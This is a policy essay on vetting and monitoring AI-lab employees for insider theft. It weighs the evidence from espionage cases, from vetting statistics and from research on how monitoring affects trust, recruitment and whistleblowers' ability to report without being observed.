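The clearance system is the largest source of data on automated checks of people's lives outside work. An alert from continuous vetting is new information that somebody needs to review, and the most common examples are things like an arrest or a debt. Jones stresses that an alert isn't a finding of wrongdoing or a suspension.

For late 2025, the Performance Accountability Council reported about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter for every hundred people enrolled. At that rate, a lab with 4,000 staff would get about 45 alerts a quarter, or 180 a year. Even if the lab had four insiders and the system found them all, the other 176 alerts would concern things like divorces, drink-driving arrests and unpaid bills. The government has reasons to want to know about those too, since it vets people for general reliability. A lab that adopts the checks to stop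 theft has a weaker claim to the information.

The number of alerts rose sharply and then fell. Czyz (2026), a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* that there were about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 and over 100,000 in the spring of 2025. The council later published a chart without printed values. Jones measured its bars and found a peak near 125,000 in the summer of 2025, then about 50,000 in the autumn and 53,000 in early 2026. The council has given no explanation. Enrolment was rising, and millions of people are unlikely to have suddenly started behaving better, so the fall probably reflects a change in the rules or the counting.

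The number of alerts waiting for an investigator rose from about 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Jamison reports that some investigators have had trouble reaching the people concerned. This backlog could delay an alert about a real spy. A lab's security team would have far fewer cases, but also far fewer people to work on them.

No published figure shows how many alerts have led to a spy. The council counts how many alerts arrive and how many people are enrolled, and in September 2026 the agency that runs the service was still collecting information on how it resolves them. The closest figures to an outcome are from the Department of Homeland Security, which rated 92 per cent of its alerts low risk, 6 per cent medium and 2 per cent high, though a high rating doesn't mean espionage. The department handled more than 500,000 alerts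 in one quarter, about ten times the council's figure for the whole government, so the two must be counting different things.

GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that more than 60 per cent of the government clearance data it reviewed from seven agencies was unreliable.

The best evidence in the system's favour is an official estimate that it finds problem behaviour three years earlier in high-risk posts and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones. Some of that gain follows from the schedule alone, because a problem that starts at a random point in a six-year cycle waits three years on average for the next reinvestigation. Finding problems sooner is still useful, but the estimate covers all kinds of problems, not only insider threats. The National Research Council has made the general point that a highly reliable test can still be of little use if it measures the wrong thing.

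The review that follows an alert matters as much as the alert. The National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee, which brings together officials and contractors, heard in March 2026 that 98 per cent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. According to the minutes (NISPPAC 2026), the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals had reviewed 1,024 proposed statements of reasons over the past year and rejected 90, about one in eleven, as factually or legally inaccurate. Investigators had already worked on those cases before the lawyers found the errors, and most labs have nobody to do that kind of legal review.

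### What earlier spies looked like

Defence researchers have studied convicted spies for decades. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), for the Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, covers 173 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007. The patterns a private-life check would look for appear in the record, though unevenly.

Money was a common motive during the Cold War, but about 80 per cent of those who began spying after 1990 apparently received no payment, so their bank statements would not have revealed a bribe. Foreign ties became more common after 1990, and more than half of the later group had relatives or close friends abroad. Resentment towards an employer drove a smaller number. In an earlier study with Martin Wiskoff, Herbig found that roughly a quarter of spies had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the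 months before they started.

These findings would make an unreliable checklist, because researchers assembled them from trials and press reports after the arrests. A resentment that a spy describes in a confession may have been invisible at the time. The studies also include only spies, so they don't show how many loyal people have the same traits. Suppose 55 per cent of spies and 50 per cent of a lab's staff have close family abroad. Leila, who has a brother abroad, is then only 1.1 times as likely to be a spy as the average colleague. AI labs recruit so internationally that this could easily be the real situation, and an indicator that is informative in the US Army may be useless to a lab.

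Financial records did help to catch Ames. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a government salary, and a colleague drew attention to his spending in 1989. Investigators eventually compared his bank deposits with the dates of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat and found that they matched. By then he had been spying for about seven years. The FBI arrested him in 1994.

Ames is the strongest example for anyone who wants to look into staff finances, but the investigators weren't screening the whole CIA. The agency had lost a string of Soviet sources, suspected that somebody had betrayed them, and had narrowed the list to people who knew about the cases. Bank records are far more useful in a small group with one traitor than across 4,000 people who may all be honest. This fits a rule that a lab should have evidence of a leak, and a short list of people who could have caused it, before it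 asks for anyone's bank statements.

Jack Teixeira's case shows what the clearance system can miss. Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, began sharing classified intelligence with friends on the chat service Discord in 2022, first by copying it out and later by posting photographs of documents. The Pentagon had announced in 2021 that its entire cleared workforce was enrolled in continuous vetting. But the vetting software checks records, and conversations in a closed chat group don't appear in them. Teixeira seems mostly to have wanted to impress his friends, and he took no money and worked for no foreign government. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the documents had spread across the internet, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

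Reading Teixeira's private messages would have caught him, but defenders of this kind of monitoring would have to explain how an agency could do it for several million people. The Air Force also had the information it needed already. Its inspector general found that colleagues had seen him taking notes on classified material and looking at intelligence unrelated to his job, and that supervisors had warned him. Some of them didn't pass on everything they knew, and his commanders hadn't heard about concerns that came up in his clearance investigation. The Air Force disciplined 15 people for failing to act properly.

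### The recorder at OpenAI

Few cases of alleged theft or spying at AI companies have produced detailed court papers. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged over the hidden recorder, is a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the device on 30 September 2026, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. It was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September.

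The complaint, as summarised in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), then relies on what the company observed. Cameras elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room half a dozen times in September, though he was not authorised to use the room. He had asked a workplace tool about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. The room had no camera, so OpenAI added one, which filmed him going in and checking behind the television. He also left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder in another room. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to understand the device and trace it to him. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

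Evidence about his private life came out after the arrest. On 14 October, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reported the FBI's claims that he had used his wife's chatbot account to work out how to plant the device, and that the family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. An 18 October memo asking the court to keep him in custody describes WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with the Saudi royal who wanted to hire him, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). In them, he said he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. Investigators also found a note headed "Riyadh tasks" that included finding a flat. His flight was on 12 October, when he was due to start parental leave.

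He has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. The charge concerns the recorder, and the complaint doesn't say what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI has seen no sign that he improperly took model weights, source code or customer data.

In May 2026, four months before the alleged bugging, the royal messaged him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he agreed. Anyone reading his messages then would have seen this, which is the best argument in the case for looking at private phones. But AI engineers often get job offers from abroad, and a lab that read everyone's messages would find plenty of people who had replied warmly. Parental leave in one's home country and a list of flats to view are also common. These facts look sinister because investigators already knew about the recorder.

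### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding was a Google software engineer who worked on its AI data centres. According to the indictment, he copied confidential files for about a year, starting in May 2022. He pasted the material into a notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own cloud account. This got past Google's software for detecting such transfers. Meanwhile, he discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up and founded another.

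On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It locked his laptop, searched its records of his network activity and found the earlier uploads. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a California office on days when Ding was in China.

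The FBI got a warrant to search his home in early January 2024 and another for his cloud accounts a week later. It arrested him in March. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

The evidence in the two cases came from these places:

| Source | OpenAI recorder (alleged) | Ding at Google |
|---|---|---|
| Company systems | Questions to a workplace tool about rooms and calendars | Uploads from Google's network to his own accounts |
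| Premises | The recorder, camera footage, a bag with a second recorder | Footage of a colleague using his badge |
| Public sources | None reported | His appearance before investors in Beijing |
| Private accounts, devices and home, reached by the FBI | WhatsApp messages, the "Riyadh tasks" note, use of his wife's chatbot | Stolen files in his cloud account and devices from his home, under warrants |

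In both cases the company found the first lead on its own systems and premises, and the FBI then investigated the suspect's private life. The private evidence helps explain what each man may have wanted, and in Ding's case the files in his account were central to the prosecution.

Google's record is less reassuring than this suggests. Its logs had held evidence of the uploads for well over a year before anyone looked. Comparing badge scans in California with network connections from China might have exposed the badge trick on the first day. Google could have fixed both failures without learning anything new about Ding's private life. The server logs wouldn't have revealed his company in China, but a search of business registers and investor events (rung 3 of the ladder of reach) might have. That seems a reasonable check on staff with access to valuable secrets, and it doesn't involve their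 phones or families.

### The insiders nobody found

Two cases can show that a company sometimes finds an insider without reading private messages, but not how often. As far as anyone outside knows, neither company was routinely searching its employees' phones, so a phone search could not have produced the first lead. Defenders of deep reach can add that insiders who are never detected don't appear in any case. Someone who explains a training method to a relative over dinner uploads nothing that would be logged and carries no recorder into the building, so any trace would be in that person's private life.

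This is a fair objection to drawing comfort from the cases, but it doesn't show that private monitoring would find the missing insiders. A lab with ten undetected thieves and a lab with none would both have no cases on record, and one could make the same argument for a method that catches nobody. Since the lab wants to intrude, it should have to offer some evidence that the intrusion works.

The history of government espionage offers a little evidence, because some spies who went undetected for years were eventually caught. Hanssen spied on and off for more than two decades inside the FBI, and Montes spied for about 17 years, although their agencies could ask far more about their lives than any lab can. The FBI identified Hanssen after paying a former Russian intelligence officer for a file on him, and identified Montes by matching clues about an unnamed Cuban agent with a colleague's old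 suspicions about her. This record is lopsided too, since it omits people whom vetting turned away or who decided not to risk spying.

A case at Twitter points the same way as Ding's. In *Criminal Complaint* (2019), the FBI agent Wu accused two former Twitter employees of acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. One had looked up the data of thousands of users. Twitter confronted him in December 2015, reportedly after a warning from Western intelligence officials, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. A jury convicted the other in 2022. He had taken a bribe, but part of it went through a relative's bank account in Lebanon, which an employer's credit report would not have shown. Twitter's own systems held a record throughout of who had accessed which user accounts. The Associated Press' *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023) describes a lawsuit by an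 aid worker who blames such spying for his 20-year sentence.

Better detection on work systems might also catch some of the people whom ordinary logs miss. The Federation of American Scientists describes a 2015 programme by the US intelligence community's research agency to develop "active indicators". These are changes to the work environment that honest and dishonest users are meant to react to differently, such as a hint that the company notices certain file searches. An honest researcher ignores the hint, while a thief may suddenly stop searching. This could reduce false alarms, because it tests what someone does with the secrets, but it would not catch someone who reveals them in conversation over dinner.

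Before using a proposed screen on anyone, a lab can estimate how many honest staff it would flag by asking employees in an anonymous survey whether they have close relatives abroad, large debts, recent job offers or a public quarrel with management. If a third of them match the profile, the screen would flag more than 1,300 people at a lab of 4,000, and the security team can drop the idea without looking at anyone's bank statements. The lab can't easily measure how many real insiders the screen would catch, because it knows of so few.

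## What monitoring does to trust and recruitment

If a screen wrongly flags 80 honest people at a lab of 4,000, it takes up investigators' time, and those 80 people may do less for the lab afterwards or leave. Colleagues who hear about it may do the same. Staff trust the lab to treat them fairly, and the lab trusts them to be loyal when nobody is checking.

Labs depend on employees' loyalty more than most employers do, since they have no record of what a researcher says about a training method over dinner. They also need staff to admit that they opened a suspicious attachment, mention that a stranger offered them consulting work, and ask about an odd device plugged into the back of a television. People mostly do these things for an employer they believe is on their side. If monitoring convinces them that the lab regards them as suspects, they may stop doing so.

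If monitoring stops 80 per cent of would-be thieves, resentment would have to make would-be thieves five times as common to cancel the gain. If monitoring stops only 5 per cent, a rise of just over 5 per cent would cancel it. Good server controls could therefore be worthwhile even if they cause a lot of resentment. Checks on private life have much less room for error, because nobody has shown that they can find insiders.

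### The hidden costs of control

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) describes the best-known experiment on this, a game played by pairs of students in Zurich. One student, the "agent", held 120 points and chose how many to give to the other, the "principal", who received double that amount. Before the agent chose, the principal could either impose a minimum or leave the choice free. A selfish agent gives nothing unless forced, so a principal who expects selfishness should impose the minimum.

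| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given under the minimum | Average given when left free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 points | 25.4 | 26.7 |

Requiring a minimum made the selfish agents give more, but many others gave less because they felt distrusted. Principals who set the lowest minimum got about half as much as those who set none. The highest minimum roughly broke even, because it forced enough out of the selfish agents to make up for what the others held back. Weak control did the most damage because it insulted agents as much as strong control did but forced them to give very little.

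A disclosure form that a trained spy can lie on looks much like a minimum of five points. Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights is closer to the minimum of 20 points, because it also constrains disloyal employees.

In another version of the game, the experimenters imposed the minimum of 10 themselves, and agents gave considerably more than when a principal had chosen it. You can't tell what your partner thinks of you from a rule imposed by someone else. This is an argument for regulating labs as Congress regulates nuclear plants, because staff might resent a check less if the law required it than if their own chief executive had chosen it.

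The result has not held up very well. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment with 476 students in 2012 and mostly found small hidden costs, so principals who imposed control earned at least as much as those who didn't. Some people do give less when they are controlled, but how many seems to vary between groups. These games are also played between strangers for a few francs. A researcher on a very high salary has far more to lose by slacking, and far more ways to hurt an employer she has come to dislike.

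### Do monitored workers break more rules?

In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. Because employers may introduce monitoring in response to theft, the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees a series of tasks with an opportunity to cheat, and the half who were told they would be under electronic surveillance cheated more than the rest.

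Thiel and colleagues' explanation is that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct because they put the responsibility on whoever is watching. This mechanism differs slightly from resentment and may be worse for a lab, because a researcher who thinks "security would have stopped me if this mattered" can be careless without being angry with anyone.

But cheating on an experimenter's task is very different from selling model weights, which carries a prison sentence, and the experiment provides little evidence about people who already have a strong reason to steal. It is better evidence about carelessness and small breaches, such as pasting code into an unapproved tool, than about espionage.

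Other field evidence is mixed. For *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored only the quality of their work. Quality improved only when mistakes carried harsh penalties, while punctuality, which nobody monitored, got substantially worse. Ten per cent of the students stole coins, and monitoring had no effect on theft. The researchers interpret the lateness as retaliation for being distrusted. Labs should worry about this in particular, because staff who resent monitoring can retaliate in ways the lab doesn't monitor.

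On the other hand, theft fell and productivity rose at 392 American restaurants that installed software to spot theft in their sales records, according to a study by Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment at a telemarketing company that collected pledges. The company docked bonuses for false pledges, and for the study it under-reported how many it had caught, so cheating looked safer than it was. According to the summary in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, cheating rose, but a substantial number of employees behaved as before.

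Monitoring restrains some people, while others behave well without it. The restaurants and the telemarketing company also monitored only a narrow range of activity on their own systems, where they could check whether each alert was right. They did not look at employees' bank accounts.

Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, give a rough idea of the average effect. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 samples. They report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship:

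- job satisfaction: −0.10
- stress: 0.11
- performance: −0.01
- counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting time or breaking rules: 0.09

A correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation between people, so the harm to the average employee is real but small. These results don't support claims that monitoring always badly damages a workplace, or that it makes people behave better. Monitoring is associated with slightly more counterproductive behaviour, but that finding comes from 11 samples, nearly all outside the laboratory. As with Thiel and colleagues' survey, it is therefore hard to tell whether monitoring causes the behaviour.

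Monitoring was linked to higher stress in real workplaces (0.16) but not in laboratory studies, where people doing a short task for a researcher have little to fear from the results. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and much of the fieldwork took place in call centres, where managers mostly want to know how fast people work. Performance may also respond differently in other settings. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) followed 223 employees in China and found a positive link between monitoring and performance.

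An average is also the wrong measure for a lab, because insider risk comes from a few employees. If monitoring makes ten people bitter and another 3,990 don't mind it, the correlation will be close to zero, but those ten might include someone who can copy the weights. None of these studies could detect such a small group.

### Notice, purpose and a say in the rules

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covered 73 samples with 17,512 people. Staff had better attitudes to their work where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, but stress went up whatever the design. Ravid and colleagues treat tracking private thoughts and feelings, for example through the content of personal email, as the most invasive kind of monitoring, followed by tracking someone's body or location, and then recording how they do their tasks.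 This order is close to that of the ladder of reach.

The stated purpose seems to matter too. Attitudes were worse when employers monitored to appraise performance or prevent losses (a correlation of −0.20) and when they gave no reason (−0.27), but very slightly better when the purpose was safety or record-keeping (0.05). The last two figures rest on three samples each, and Siegel and colleagues found too little evidence to distinguish firmly between purposes.

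Security monitoring at a lab doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Ravid and colleagues put "loss prevention" in the same category as performance appraisal, but they put protecting employees and organisations from harm under safety. A lab that watches its servers for theft is doing both. Whether staff see the monitoring as appraisal or safety probably depends on how the lab uses the data. If a manager brings up a door log in a performance review even once, staff will probably stop believing the safety explanation.

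Thiel and colleagues tested fair treatment as a remedy, varying how respectfully the administrator dealt with participants and whether participants received the cash they had been promised. Monitored people who felt fairly treated were less likely to cheat. Thiel and colleagues also recommend giving staff notice and a say, but they did not test this. They cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70 per cent, though saying in a survey that you accept monitoring takes little commitment.

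Bradley Alge reported in 2001 that people in experiments found computer surveillance fairer and less invasive when it covered only activities relevant to the job and when they had some input into it. A lab gives up that job relevance when it extends monitoring from its servers to employees' bank statements.

A good reason may make moderate monitoring tolerable, but not intensive monitoring. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes a 2017 study by Holt, Lang and Sutton of how prospective employees react to company descriptions. People considered a company with high levels of monitoring less ethical and may have been less likely to accept a job there. The usual justifications did not change their view of its ethics.

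The review *The algorithmic management paradox* cites experiments in which surveillance by an algorithm reduced people's sense of autonomy more than the same surveillance by a person, especially when its purpose was to evaluate them. Labs will still be tempted to use AI to monitor employees, partly because human monitors might gossip. An automated risk score that no human will explain is probably the worst case.

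### Meta's recording software

The clearest recent example of staff turning against monitoring at an AI developer is a Meta program unrelated to security. In April 2026 the company told its US employees that the program, called the Model Capability Initiative, would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional screenshots, to train AI agents. According to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026), it ran on specific work-related apps and websites, and the announcement said all employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

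Meta told staff about the program and its purpose, but at first they could not opt out. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition to scrap the program. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared that they were training their replacements. In June Meta let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, but opponents replied that they wanted it gone "entirely, immediately, forever".

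An engineer at Meta discovered that data collected by its employee-tracking program was open to the whole company. The exposure covered 45,000 database tables, including private conversations and performance data, according to a security notice quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Staff said on internal forums that they had warned about this. Meta halted the program on 22 June, and its spokesperson said there was no sign that any employee had looked at the data improperly, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*. The program was still suspended in mid-September, and Meta has indicated that taking part would be optional if it came back.

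This is limited evidence. The signatories were a small minority of Meta's workforce, and no published figures show how many people left because of the recording. *‘We’ve made mistakes’* (Dunham, 2026) reports that the company's AI overhaul had displaced nearly 20 per cent of its staff, which would have hurt morale even without the software. People who have just seen colleagues lose their jobs are also likely to distrust a tool that learns how they work.

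All of this happened on rung 1. Meta recorded work on company laptops, where the law gives employees little protection, yet it provoked a revolt and failed to guard the sensitive data it collected. Labs therefore can't assume that monitoring their own systems will be uncontroversial.

OpenAI's stricter secrecy has drawn milder objections, at least in public. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had restricted information to the people on each project, and that staff working on one model had to check that a colleague was also on the project before discussing it in shared office space. Some staff complained of inconvenience, finding their work difficult at first, and the company gradually gave more people access. At xAI, by contrast, tutors had to put tracking software on their own laptops, and at least one reportedly resigned.

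### Wen Ho Lee and the weapons laboratories

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born US citizen, worked on nuclear weapons codes at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In March 1999, The New York Times reported that China had stolen American warhead secrets from a government laboratory. Two days later, the University of California, which ran Los Alamos, fired Lee at the urging of Energy Secretary Bill Richardson.

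Prosecutors charged Lee in December 1999 with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear data, but never with spying. He had copied some of the data onto portable tapes. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, and pleaded guilty to a single count in September 2000. The judge, James Parker, apologised to him from the bench for the government's treatment of him. Information that investigators had collected about his private life also leaked to journalists, including details of his finances, travel and polygraph tests. Lee sued over the leaks, and in 2006 the government and five news organisations paid him about $1.6 million to settle.

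The Energy Department introduced polygraph tests for staff in sensitive programs in 1999, and Congress soon extended them to thousands more. Many laboratory scientists objected that the tests had no scientific basis, and the National Research Council largely agreed in 2002. The department dropped most routine testing in 2006.

Early in 2000, Ling-chi Wang, a professor of ethnic studies at Berkeley, and associations of Asian American academics called on Asian American scientists not to apply for jobs at the weapons laboratories. That July, The New York Times reported that Asian and Asian American scientists were staying away, particularly from Los Alamos.

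It isn't possible to say how much of this the polygraphs caused. Technology companies were hiring heavily in 2000, which must have drawn some people away from government work in the desert, and Lee's supporters were mainly angry that investigators seemed to have picked him for his ancestry. This distinction is useful for a lab, because everyone in a sensitive program had to take the polygraph and many hated it, but the call for a boycott came from the group whose members thought they could be singled out next.

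### What the China Initiative did to scientists

In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a program to prosecute economic espionage and theft of trade secrets on behalf of China. Many of its cases against academics instead concerned whether they had disclosed their Chinese funding or positions on grant applications. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. MIT Technology Review found in 2021 that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants it could identify were of Chinese heritage, and that about a quarter of those charged had been convicted. The department ended the program in February 2022.

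Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now avoided applying for them. Yet 89 per cent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

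Xie and colleagues also used publication records to follow scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States and then moved abroad. The number leaving each year rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share going to China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 per cent.

The survey probably over-represents worried people, since they had more reason to answer it. Departures were also rising long before 2018, as Chinese universities got richer and recruited harder, and the pandemic disrupted people's plans. So we can't tell from the data how many departures the prosecutions caused, though it would be surprising if they caused none.

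Criminal charges are much worse than a lab's security interview, but the China Initiative is relevant because it led to prosecutions over omissions on disclosure forms. A researcher who believes that forgetting to list a cousin or an honorary title could end her career will either avoid foreign contacts or stop reporting them. A lab that wants honest answers at rung 4 should let people correct a form late without penalty, and tell them so in writing before asking any questions.

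### Whom a lab could lose

Roughly 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023, according to figures from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Just Security cites. Just Security also cites MacroPolo, a think tank's tracker of AI talent, which found that 38 per cent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Companies do not publish these figures for their own staff.

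Most questions in a foreign-influence check will therefore apply to most of the people the labs want to hire. If such a check deterred one in ten of those born or educated abroad, a lab would lose about 7 per cent of the leading candidates. These people have other options, and the Chinese government runs programs to recruit them. They were already nervous. After the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026, The Information reported renewed concern across the industry about a crackdown on foreign talent.

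Driving researchers away also leaks information, because they leave with everything they remember and California won't enforce a contract that forbids them to work for a rival. Trade-secret law still applies to them, but it does little to protect a general understanding of what works, and even less in Beijing.

The extreme precedent is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the US government withdrew his clearance because it suspected he had been a Communist. It then kept him in the country under surveillance until 1955, when it let him go to China, where he led its missile program. No one can know whether he would have stayed if the government had left him alone, but he had applied for American citizenship the year before he lost his clearance.

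### The case for accepting the cost

Defenders of intensive vetting can point out that hundreds of thousands of contractor employees accept continuous vetting, and that Los Alamos recovered from the boycott and now employs well over 15,000 people. Many are proud of the work and consider the reporting rules only a nuisance. If physicists will list their foreign friends in order to design warheads, machine-learning researchers might accept similar rules.

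But the clearance system recruits almost entirely from US citizens, so its success is weak evidence about the 70 per cent. The people who disliked the questions also never applied, so satisfaction among those who stayed is a poor guide.

The more serious reply is that labs could compensate staff with higher pay, since they have plenty of money and the average harm in the meta-analyses is small, but this works poorly if the risk falls mostly on a few people. Suppose the lab's screen leads to the dismissal of eight of the 80 honest people it flags, and each loses $10 million in future earnings. Spread evenly across 4,000 staff, the expected loss is $20,000 each, which a frontier lab could easily add to everyone's salary. If nearly all of the risk falls on the 500 people who have close family in a country that targets AI companies, the expected loss is $160,000 for each of them. The lab could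 hardly pay them extra for it, because setting salaries by family origin would invite a discrimination claim. Higher pay for everyone would still leave Leila, whose brother lives abroad, with a much larger risk than most of her colleagues.

Theft also destroys trust, which critics of monitoring tend to overlook. After the alleged bugging at OpenAI, executives had reason to wonder about everyone who had used the corridor. If an employee sold the weights, innocent researchers would face interviews, locked projects and rumours about who was next, and foreign staff would probably be treated worst. The polygraphs at Los Alamos followed a suspected theft. A lab with lax server security risks a similar crackdown, so employees have their own reasons to want good access controls and logs that someone reads.

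This argument supports whichever measures best prevent theft, and gives no particular support to collecting information on employees' private lives. It also suggests that labs should settle the rules early, while nobody is frightened, because an executive is unlikely to write a fair policy in the week after losing the company's best model. Staff could help to draft a policy that states what the security team may ask for after a theft, from whom, and on what evidence.

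## Whether staff can still raise concerns unobserved

A policy on what a security team may ask for after a theft also determines how much the team will learn about employees who have complained about the lab. Leila's phone holds her messages to regulators and lawyers along with everything else, so an investigator looking for a thief will come across them.

Someone who reports wrongdoing can have three kinds of cover:

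- A confidential report goes to a person who knows who sent it and promises not to say.
- An anonymous report goes to a person who doesn't know who sent it, though they may be able to work it out.
- An unobserved report leaves the employer unable to learn who made it, or that anyone did.

Whoever receives a report can promise confidentiality or accept anonymity, but can't promise that nobody observed the employee making it, because that depends on what other data the employer collects.

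Protection from retaliation differs from being able to report unobserved because it matters only once the employer has found out. It lets an employee sue if the company dismisses or demotes her for what she said, but she usually has to show that the company knew or suspected she was the source. The case can take years, and she may struggle to find work in the meantime. An employee whose report goes unnoticed avoids both the retaliation and the lawsuit.

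### A letter to the attorney general

Suppose Leila is one of the forty people who can copy her lab's model weights, and she believes the lab skipped a safety test before a release. One evening she writes to the California attorney general's office from her own laptop at home. What the lab could learn depends on how far up the ladder of reach it goes:

1. Company systems and premises. The lab doesn't see the letter. But its logs show who opened the test results in the weeks before, so if the attorney general asks about that test, the lab can draw up a short list. If Leila looked up the state's hotline on her work laptop, she is probably at the top of it.
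2. Work done on personal devices. A work profile tells the lab nothing more. If the lab manages the whole laptop, or routes its traffic through the company network, it may see which sites she visits and that she installed an encrypted messaging app last week.
3. Public and commercial records. These usually reveal nothing unless she sues and her name appears in a court file. But data brokers also sell location histories, and one might include a phone that spends its nights at her address and one afternoon at a law firm.
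4. Facts she must report. If a form asks for all outside contacts on sensitive subjects, she has to name the official or break the policy. A lab that finds out later can dismiss her for the omission without mentioning the letter.
5. Private devices and accounts. The lab sees the letter, any reply and her emails to her lawyer.
6. The home and physical surveillance. A camera at her desk may film the screen, and a detective can follow her to the lawyer's office.
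7. Family and friends. An investigator who talks to her husband may hear that she has been worried about work and has hired a lawyer.

An employee who is careful about what she opens at work can probably stay unobserved up to rung 3. From rung 4 onwards, being careful helps much less, because the lab either asks her directly or looks at the letter.

A lab can identify an employee who raised a concern without reading what she wrote. In 2017 the National Security Agency looked for whoever had sent a classified report to the news site The Intercept. According to the FBI's affidavit, six people had printed the report. One of them, Reality Winner, had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. The emails were about a podcast, not the report, but the contact was enough to single her out, and she later went to prison. Winner's disclosure was a crime, but the same method works equally well on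 lawful disclosures. If an employee complains about a test that only six people ran, the lab can rule out nearly everyone else.

Contact records also reveal a good deal about what people discussed. For a study published in 2016, Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell collected the phone records of more than 800 volunteers without recording any calls. From one person's calls to cardiologists, a pharmacy and a hotline for a heart monitor, they inferred that the person had a heart condition. Leila's calls to an employment lawyer and then a state office would be easier to interpret.

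### Signal chats at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers on 1 October 2026 is the best-documented recent case of a lab searching for leakers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relies on The Wall Street Journal, reports that the search began after a September article about the design of a new model, Astra. Security staff called Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

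*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company reportedly found the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. These messages delete themselves after a set time, but the chat stays on the phone, along with the contact's name and the timer setting.

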